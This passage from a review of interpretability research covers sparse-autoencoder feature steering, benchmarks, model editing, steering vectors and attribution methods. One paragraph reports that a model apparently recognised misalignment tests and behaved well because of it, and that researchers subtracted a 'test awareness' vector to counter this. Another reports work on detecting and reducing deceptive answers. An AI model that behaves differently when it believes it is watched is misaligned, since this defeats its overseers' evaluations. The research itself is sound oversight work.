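Suppressing the feature removes disclaimers, which fits the label (left half of the table). Contrary to the label, amplifying it also removes them (right half). At +500, the model often wrote musings about itself instead, and in one answer it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection".

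Much of the text at +500 was poor, however. Only 12 of the 96 answers had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the others began to repeat phrases, but none were flagged by the usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for single words or characters repeated many times in a row. The feature also did not meet the rule the researchers had set in advance for recognising a coherent change of voice. Disclaimers clearly gave way to contemplative language, but on Qwen the new voice was fully coherent in only a minority of answers.

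They found a cleaner case in a small Gemma model. Suppressing a feature whose label described AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans, at a strength of −200, reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers. Answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was as good as normal by the same measures. The label failed only partly, because it correctly predicted fewer disclaimers but gave users no reason to expect the "we".

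It is unclear how common such changes are. A search through the 50 Qwen features most associated with introspective answers found no other coherent example, but it had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text is already breaking down at the steering strengths that change its style. The labels also came from the model's own answers to a small set of prompts. Standard labelling over a large collection of text might have identified the contemplative voice.

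Ronge and colleagues report smaller oddities of the same kind. They amplified a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" and prompted the model with "My favorite sport is", which it normally continued with baseball. It continued with soccer at strength 1 and with tennis only at strength 2. Another feature, about coffee and health, produced coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6 and 8. Each example alone is weak evidence, because it is a continuation sampled with one fixed random seed, and any small disturbance might change baseball to soccer. Steering with a random direction of the same size would have shown whether the change depended on the tennis feature.

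The same experiments also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it tended to have little influence.

### Features that stand in for each other

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, labeled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. With the features suppressed, a recipe for tomato soup kept its layout but had the meaningless placeholder "Vc. 100+" beside the difficulty level and the main ingredient. The three labels would not lead a user to expect this damage.

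The placeholder text is specific to the original three features. To test whether removing any three features that carry content would produce it, the two researchers suppressed five other sets of three. They chose sets that were active on ordinary instructions and matched the original set in size and in how little they overlapped. None of the 360 answers contained the placeholders, although many were damaged in other ways.

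Another possibility is that suppressing three features produces placeholders because it changes the activations more than suppressing one does. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at twice the strength distorts the activations about as much as suppressing all three, but it produced placeholders in only 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the group. The samples are small, however, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In a Llama model, the same comparison gave broken text in 20.8% of answers for the group and 12.5% for the single feature, which is not a clear difference. Random directions of matching size broke none of the 120 answers.

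In all three models, pushing along these features did more harm than pushing equally hard in a random direction, so the evidence for this effect is strong. The evidence that the features compensate for one another, as h2 and h3 do in the toy network, is weaker and comes mainly from Qwen.

### Different effects in different contexts

The experiments so far mostly compare steered text with a label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked the more basic question of whether a feature has a consistent effect at all. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes the same feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

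For each context c in which the feature is active, the researchers run the later layers twice, starting from the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation. One run keeps the feature and the other sets it to zero:

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so its errors do not count as effects of the feature. The next step scales each Δ(c) to length 1, giving a direction v(c), and averages the agreement between all pairs of different contexts:

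C = average of v(c) · v(c′)

If removing a feature lowers only the score of "France" in every context, all the directions are the same and C is 1. If removing another feature lowers "apple" in one context and "car" in the next, the two directions have nothing in common and C is 0. When C is low, the method looks for other simple patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but point both ways, or effects that combine a few shared directions.

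The researchers applied this to one layer of Gemma-2-2B and two groups of features. Features in the first group are tied to content, and help change which country the model assigns to a city without changing facts such as the city's language. Features in the second group are tied to a function, such as copying the word that followed a phrase earlier in the prompt, or applying a made-up rule like "Every storpist is a stopin". The researchers found the second group by looking for features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples, regardless of the words in them.

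Adding up the results for three types of sparse autoencoder gives these totals:

| Effect of removing the feature | Content features | Function features |
|---|---|---|
| One steady direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Another simple pattern | 2,058 (19.4%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| No simple pattern found | 8,549 (80.4%) | 233 (97.5%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

A function feature counts once for every task in which it appeared, and the content column leaves out features with too few measurable effects.

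The features can be important even without a steady direction. In a task where the prompt defines which words go with which label, removing nine function features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average.

A feature's effects can vary with context and still be predictable. If a label said "copies the word that followed this phrase earlier", a reader could work out that removing the feature should lower "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The reader could not work this out from a label that names a topic, or from a steering vector that pushes the same way every time. The problem is milder for content features, because the label would still be right about the subject. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and of words connected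 with other languages in the next, depending on the grammar.

The study examined one fairly small model at one layer, with at most 64 contexts per feature. It also removed features instead of amplifying them, and adding a large vector may have a more uniform effect than removing a small natural one.

### Moving one concept and disturbing others

A label normally names one concept, which suggests that steering the feature will change only that concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on sentences whose concepts they knew in advance, because they generated them from a grammar that set each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. They studied sparse autoencoders for two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

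By measures based on activation, the features looked clean. Most were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. For the steering test, the researchers chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept and set it to five times its normal maximum. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations, recorded what changed in the final layer. One of the scores was

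selectivity = size of the change in the target concept / sum of the sizes of the changes in the other concepts

Steering moved the target concepts in the intended direction. But average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve set-ups, so the side effects added up to three or four times the intended effect. This sum covers several other concepts, so each individual side effect may be smaller than the intended one. A few features were much more selective, with scores around 1 or higher.

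In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features in the small model Phi-3 Mini also made it refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores on factual and reasoning questions. The model did not refuse any of those questions, so refusals cannot explain the lower scores. The researchers had picked these features for their effects, without using labels, so choosing features that affect the output as well as detect something in the input does not prevent such side effects.

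Measurements may still predict side effects that a label does not. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). But their probes tracked only four chosen concepts, and would not have registered damage like that in the soup recipe, which lost its ingredients when features that were harmless one at a time were steered together.

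Two other studies try to predict steering problems before any intervention. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours pushes the model into refusing at a much lower steering strength than an isolated feature does. Steering along such a direction also partly adds the neighbours. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) combines several statistics, which in Llama 3.1 8B predicted both a feature's side effects and the stability of its effect better than the frequency or size of its activations did.

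### Where labels have predicted effects

The most convincing successes involve features for a concrete topic or a recognisable style. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in the middle of Llama 3.1, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", that is active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a sentence about a Brazilian crop popular at Swedish breakfasts.

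More abstract labels sometimes predicted the effect of steering too. Amplifying a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sorrowful one, and amplifying a feature labelled with the phrase "would have" filled a description of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements. The researchers selected both these examples and the failures, so neither set shows how often labels predict the effect of steering.

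Some quantitative evidence also suggests that labels predict the effects of steering. In Claude 3 Sonnet, turning up features labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy on that test, while the other maintained it. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a Llama feature labelled as an encyclopedic style of writing about AI capabilities, the associated vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80% of recipes and practical instructions. The text remained varied, and 83.3% of the answers passed the stricter repetition check that most of the Qwen answers had failed.

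Even a label that describes a real effect may not be enough to choose a feature by. More than 150 features across the layers of Llama 3.1 have labels that mention coffee. Five of them are in the same layer, and when the researchers wrote a list of words to suit each of the five labels, only the feature for cafés and coffee culture responded most strongly to its own list. Three features in different layers, including the one that is active on "coffin", share the label "references to coffee", but each changes the model's text differently.

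## Can a model be steered well without a correct account of how it works?

People can steer a model by testing many features and keeping those that work, or by building a steering vector from example prompts instead of using features. Neither method requires an account of how the model produces its behaviour, and on present evidence both often work better than picking a feature by its label. People must still be able to predict, to some extent, what a change will do in order to steer with it.

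### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues developed a quick test for finding features that steer well. They start with the 20 output tokens that a feature's direction favours most. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures whether amplifying the feature really makes the listed tokens more probable. The researchers run the model on the words "In my experience," with and without the feature strongly amplified. For each run they take the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

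P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P(feature amplified) − P(normal)

The feature that made the model write fluently about hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The feature that is active on "primary" but steers badly has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005.

Across 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few features had both, and steering with those few could give odd results. Amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over, and amplifying one for "long" produced "term". The model seems to continue as if it had just read the feature's word, so a feature that both detects and promotes a word may be worse for steering than one that only promotes it.

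The researchers then counted how often the listed tokens appeared in steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for unselected features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The output score and the count use the same 20 tokens, so some of this gain is built in. A more independent test would require a judge to read the text.

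### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, a method had to make a Gemma 2 model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

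score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat the concept's name. These were the average scores over two models and two layers of each:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| A prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
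| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, and it requires no knowledge of the model's insides. The last two rows are even more direct evidence on whether a better match between a feature's activation and the concept helps steering. Picking the feature whose activation best separated text with the concept from text without it raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but did not improve steering.

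The benchmark may underrate SAEs. Wu and colleagues note that the labels came from an automatic pipeline that favours individual words over more abstract ideas, so some of the poor results reflect poor labels. Prompting also has an advantage in the comparison, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, because developers train these models to follow prompts.

Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the benchmark on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. This selection raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. At the same layers, LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting about 1.07. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the lower SAE scores in the original benchmark. The scores rose by factors of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 relative to their own run without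 selection.

Selection also removes the concepts whose features fail the test, while the competing methods had to handle every concept. Someone who needs a particular concept may find that no feature for it passed.

### Do better labels go with better steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, approached the question on a larger scale. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, which was how accurately its labels predicted activation on new text, and a steering score from the AxBench procedure. They then compared every pair of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation:

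τ = share of pairs ranked the same way by both scores − share ranked opposite ways

The correlation was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more accurate labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and indistinguishable from zero among the densest. Accurate labels are therefore only weak evidence that an SAE will steer well. These results use averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the better-labelled of two features in the same SAE will steer better.

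Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little influence were obscuring the relationship, and proposed a new way to remove them, called Delta Token Confidence. In the version they used, it is the change in the negative logarithm of the top token's probability:

ΔC = −log p(top token, feature amplified) + log p(top token, normal)

If amplifying a feature lowers the probability of the most likely next token from 0.5 to 0.1, then ΔC = ln 5 ≈ 1.6. A feature that barely changes that probability has a ΔC near 0. The researchers kept the features with the largest changes in either direction, without looking at which tokens became more probable.

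They report that this criterion improved steering by 52.52% on average over selection by output score. The average scores they give for each model imply smaller gains:

| Model | No selection | Output score | ΔC | Gain of ΔC over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

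They also tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably inflates their method's scores. Still, selecting features by either measure of influence roughly doubled the scores, so most of the benefit comes from discarding features that do very little, like h1 in the three-unit network.

Wang and colleagues also say that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes among the features they selected. But the figure behind this claim, −0.069, is the correlation between an SAE's interpretability score and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. An SAE that steered well to begin with has less room for a large percentage gain. The result shows that SAEs with accurate labels do not benefit more from selection, but it leaves open whether labels matter among the features that steer best.

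A high AxBench score could not show that labels are irrelevant, because a feature scores well only if amplifying it produces the concept named in its label. These experiments show that steering can work when a label misdescribes what activates a feature, but they cannot show that it works when the label misdescribes what amplifying the feature does.

### The partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen called their 2026 study a partial rebuttal of AxBench. The features they matched to Stack Exchange tags steered about as well as the LoRA reference for several forums, though not as well as prompting. Removing the filter on output score from their procedure lowered the scores only modestly. Their features also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both groups kept their original automatic labels. In this study, a good match in activation identified features with the expected effect.

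That seems to contradict AxBench, which found that the best detector of a concept steers no better than the feature with the matching label, but the two procedures differ. AxBench fixes the concept first and then takes the best available feature, even if it is a poor one. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only their clearest matches, and many concepts have no feature that matches them so clearly.

Even after this result, Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for products. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, where a successful intervention can confirm a feature's label.

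### A large effect can be the wrong effect

Selecting features for their influence carries its own risk. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried to make a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model decline questions about unfamiliar people and things but still answer questions about familiar ones. One SAE feature distinguished known from unknown entities fairly well, with a score of 0.814 where 0.5 is chance, but steering with it did not improve the model's refusals.

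Ablating 200 features at once, or 0.3% of the dictionary, appeared far more promising. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200, a comparison that many steering studies lack. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct, and found that the ablation was making the model invent more answers. On known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct answers had fallen from 8% to 0%.

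The random control showed that removing just any 200 features would not have the same effect. It could not show that the change was an improvement, because that depends on the content of the answers. The model was already getting few answers right, so its accuracy could not fall far before reaching 0%, but these figures give no evidence of better calibration.

Steering many features together can work when researchers measure the outcome they want. *AudioSAE* (2026) steered 100 features of Whisper, a speech recogniser that sometimes outputs words for recordings with no speech. False detections fell from 37% to 11%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering three times as hard badly damaged the transcription of real speech. The researchers didn't need to know how the 100 features worked together to choose a good strength, because they measured both the benefit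 and the harm.

Amplifying a selected feature more strongly may not steadily increase its effect. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) covers features in multiple-choice question answering, each amplified at three increasing strengths. The size of the effect grew at every step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases for selected features, compared with 46.6% for random features that were active on the same questions. Users who need to control the size of the effect, and not just turn it on or off, therefore have to test each feature at the strengths they plan to use.

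### Choosing where to edit

Unlike steering, editing changes the model's weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer. An account of the mechanism might seem more important for editing, since replacing a fact would presumably require knowing where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

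To locate each fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

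tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p normal − p noisy)

If restoring a layer brings the probability back to 0.6, the tracing effect there is 0.599/0.922, or about 0.65. A high value indicates that the activations at that layer carry the information needed for the answer.

The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. If the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, edits at a given layer should succeed most for the facts with the largest tracing effects there.

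Edits were not more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these comparisons the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of the variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It was most informative with fine-tuning in an artificial task that closely resembles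 tracing, where the edit must make the model answer the noisy prompt correctly.

The residual stream probably explains this, because a strong enough addition at one layer can override what several others contribute. Many layers could hold a fact, even though only some do. Hase and colleagues therefore do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it shows where the model carries information, not where a change works best. Tracing also helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens, so the account of the mechanism was useful for choosing the token but not the layer.

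The study used short English prompts about simple facts, and GPT-J is small by current standards. Hase and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently.

### What a successful edit shows about a location

Later work more clearly separated successful steering from a correct account of the mechanism. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within its attention modules). An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers, and made the model more truthful by adding a vector at those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads worked far better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. By ordinary standards, this was good evidence that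 truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

They then replaced the simple vectors with edits optimised using a training objective that favours true answers over false ones. Optimised edits at the selected heads made the model about as truthful as training across all the attention heads did, but optimised edits at random heads were often just as effective. The researchers also tried editing 24 heads individually and found five where the edit worked as well as the larger edits, though none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

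A successful edit at some location is therefore weak evidence that the model normally does the job there. Knowing which heads carry the information still helps when the edit adds a simple vector computed from activations, because the selected heads clearly worked better in that case. An optimised edit can be made almost anywhere.

The definition of a successful edit matters too. Joshi and colleagues point to evidence that edited models can return to the old answer when the prompt is paraphrased. Hase and colleagues checked paraphrases and again found that tracing did not help, but their paraphrases always kept the exact wording of the subject. Edits in the right place might still hold up better under broader rewording.

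### Steering with the difference between prompts

The simplest steering vectors come from contrasting prompts:

w = average activation with the property − average activation without it

To make a politeness vector, for example, researchers run the model on polite and rude text, average the activations for each, and subtract the rude average from the polite one. This method involves no features, labels or hypotheses about the mechanism.

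The three-unit network shows why this can work well. Its activations are (1, 1, 1) on text about dogs and (0, 0, 0) on other text, so w is (1, 1, 1). Adding w to text that is not about dogs raises the output from 0 to 1. Subtracting w from dog text lowers h2 and h3 together and takes the output from 1 to 0, so steering works even if the person who made the vector doesn't know about the backup unit. The vector also changes h1, which is unnecessary but harmless here.

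The method's weakness has the same source. The vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, so if all the dog texts were also cheerful, it would probably make the output more cheerful too.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model showed none, apparently because it could recognise the tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, which made them usable again. A prompt claiming that the user was real would have been a poor substitute, since a test could contain the same claim. Nanda stresses that a single pair of prompts was enough, and that the ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer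 whole models contributed nothing to this result.

The example shows that a vector can be useful without an account of the mechanism, but the test results can have more than one explanation. A model that misbehaves more under the vector may no longer detect that it is being tested. Alternatively, the vector might promote misbehaviour directly or weaken the effects of the model's training more generally. The results would show the developer how the model behaves with real users only in the first case. Comparing the vector with others of the same size, and checking that it does not affect ordinary harmless conversations, would help distinguish these explanations.

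In AxBench, difference vectors steered better than SAE features, though far less well than prompts. Nanda similarly reports that his team found SAEs good at suggesting hypotheses about a model when they did not know what to look for, but that simpler methods did better when they already had a concept in mind. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues build contrastive steering into training to reduce hallucination, which avoids having to intervene every time the model runs.

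A steering vector can also work while the available summary of it is wrong. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* gives two reasons why passing a vector through an SAE and reading the labels of the resulting features produces a misleading summary. First, SAEs are trained on ordinary activations, which a steering vector does not resemble because it is a difference between activations. Second, a vector can point away from a feature, as when it reduces formality, but an SAE cannot give a feature a negative value. Vectors rebuilt from the SAE's features often fail to steer as the originals did.

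### Control handles and causal variables

Joshi and colleagues call a direction a control handle if adding more or less of it reliably shifts the output. A control handle may not be a causal variable, meaning a quantity that the model itself computes and then uses to produce the behaviour. Similarly, pushing a clock's minute hand changes the time it shows, though the clock does not keep time that way. Steering a model along a direction therefore does not show that the model "has a refusal variable" or "represents honesty" along that direction.

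A direction that can be used to steer a model may not be a causal variable, for several reasons. It may combine several concepts, as the cheerful dog vector does. It may be one of many directions that work equally well, as in the truthfulness experiment. It may also affect later layers in a way that the model's own activations never do, especially when the steering is strong.

Defenders of steering as evidence can reply that some steering vectors behave as a causal variable should. Joshi and colleagues list results that would strengthen the case that a vector is such a variable. If a vector made from one set of prompts works on very different ones, it probably does not depend on a quirk of the original set. If it changes the target behaviour and little else, it is less likely to be a mix of several concepts. And if its effects combine in the expected way with other changes to the model, it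 fits into the computation as a variable would.

Glover reports in *Caught and Corrected* that a single difference vector distinguishes a model's deceptive answers from its honest ones, with scores between 0.84 and 0.97 in four models. Adding the same vector makes the models more honest even when they are prompted to keep lying. It is informative that one vector does both, because other researchers have found directions that detect deception but do not change it.

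*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) provides a similar result for SAE features. Researchers edited road scenes to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and noted which features responded. They then amplified those features without editing the scene. Features that responded more strongly to the edits also tended to increase braking more when amplified. The researchers compared only the most responsive features, so the result does not show how typical those features are, but the two measurements were independent.

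This evidence makes it more plausible that the models use these directions, but doesn't prove it. The optimised edits at random heads made Alpaca more truthful while keeping its answers informative, so edits in many places can produce a specific effect. In the three-unit network, the vector (1, 1, 1) works on every text and has no side effects, even though one of its three components does nothing. An interchange intervention along the direction is a more direct test because it keeps the change within the direction's normal range, whereas steering may push far beyond it.

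Someone who steers a model only on the kinds of prompts they have already tested can ignore whether their account of the mechanism is correct. It matters when the prompts change. Joshi and colleagues note that steering vectors can become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and argue that success on a test task carries over only if the test has excluded explanations that would fail elsewhere. A user can exclude many of these explanations by testing on a wider range of prompts, without any theory of the mechanism. But this isn't possible when nobody can reproduce the important cases beforehand, such as how a model behaves when it correctly detects that it is no longer being tested.

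## Do attribution maps and attribution graphs show what the model used?

A developer who cannot reproduce the important cases in advance can still try to find out what the model relied on in the cases at hand. Attribution maps do this by scoring the words or pixels of the input, and attribution graphs also trace a route through the model's internal features. Whether either can be read as a list of causes depends on how the scores were computed and what the reader wants to change.

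### Three ways to score an input

Let f be the model's output, such as a score for "spam", and let xⱼ be the value of one word or pixel. The three best-known scores for that input are

gradient: ∂f/∂xⱼ

integrated gradient: (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Shapley value: average over all orders of [f(j and the inputs before it) − f(the inputs before it)]

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when xⱼ changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input. To compute the Shapley value, one adds the inputs one at a time, keeping the rest at their baseline values, and records how much the output changes when input j is added. SHAP is a popular method based on this value.

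Suppose a spam filter gives one point for "prize" and one for "urgent" but caps the total at one point. A message contains both words, and the baseline message contains neither.

| Score | "prize" | "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output if the word is deleted | 0 | 0 |

The filter used the words, but their gradients are zero because the total is already above the cap. The other two methods sensibly split the credit between the words, but deleting "prize" would not halve the spam score, because "urgent" is enough on its own to reach the cap.

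### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether heat maps depend on a network's learned weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down. Maps that explain the classifier's decisions should change when its weights do, and plain gradient maps did. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, barely changed when the upper layers became random. They looked much like the output of a simple edge detector.

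A map that outlines a bird can therefore look convincing just because the picture contains a bird. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the model uses the pixels.

Attention weights seemed to avoid this problem because the model computes them itself. They set how much information an attention module takes from each token, and researchers often drew them as heat maps over a sentence. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights show which words a prediction depends on, using recurrent networks with an attention layer. The weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with how much deleting each word changed the prediction. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

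Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input, and a trained model might never produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make predictions similar to the original model's, but with attention weights as different from its weights as possible. They then gave the weights from the original and alternative models to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. This network performed better with the original weights, so those weights carried information about which words matter. But on some datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did as well as one with learned attention, so attention could explain little there.

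The two sets of results are compatible, because attention weights can point to relevant words even when other weights would give the same answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relays the further criticism that attention heat maps often help researchers build intuitions without producing a claim that an experiment could refute.

### The impossibility theorem

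In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what anyone can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone.

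When a model has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's attribution, regardless of how the model uses it. Suppose two loan models use only the applicant's income, and both give a score of 0 at an income of 0 and 0.6 at 50,000. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it peaks at 40,000 and then falls. With a baseline income of 0, a complete method must give income an attribution of 0.6 in both models. An applicant who earns 50,000 cannot tell from this number whether a higher income would raise their score.

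The theorem extends this to models with many inputs under two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the range of changes the user cares about, as a black image normally does. The models under consideration must also be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the example and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. For any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between two kinds of local behaviour,

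specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

These are the rule's worst-case success rates on models of each kind. A rule with a rate of at least 90% on falling models can guarantee only 10% on rising ones, which is no better than guessing. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that changing the input would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took a score of zero to mean that changing a patient eligibility rule would have no effect.

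Real networks may not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes to an input. For larger changes, the researchers recommend defining the change of interest and running the model on many altered inputs.

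*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model. But the theorem's counterexamples are not very complicated, since they need only two straight pieces outside the region of interest. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones. That would help with the spam filter, where "prize" and "urgent" would get a joint score of 1, which is exactly how far the filter's score falls if the sender deletes both.

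Attributions to a network's internal connections are easier to check, because an experimenter can change each connection and measure the effect. *FlyHack* (2026) did this in a visual model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. Attribution methods generally ranked the important connections highly, but the sizes of their scores were meaningful only for the intervention they were designed for, such as setting a connection to zero. Even then, integrated gradients missed 127 of the 400 most important connections (20 for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour), ranking them outside its top 40 for that combination. About 44% of those it missed were inhibitory.

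### Building an attribution graph

Scores for inputs leave out the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs of those steps for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Train a substitute.** A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of a multi-layer perceptron and predicts the perceptron's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one.
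2. **Fix one prompt.** Run the original model and keep its attention weights and scaling factors. Put the transcoder in place of the perceptrons, and add an error node wherever its prediction is off, equal to the missing amount.
3. **Trace contributions.** The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the weight from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Prune.** Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.
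5. **Label and group.** Name the features, mostly by hand, and merge those that do the same job on this prompt.
6. **Intervene.** Change the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Pruning has to count indirect routes as well as direct ones. If the matrix A holds the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring signs, then total influence is

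B = A + A² + A³ + …

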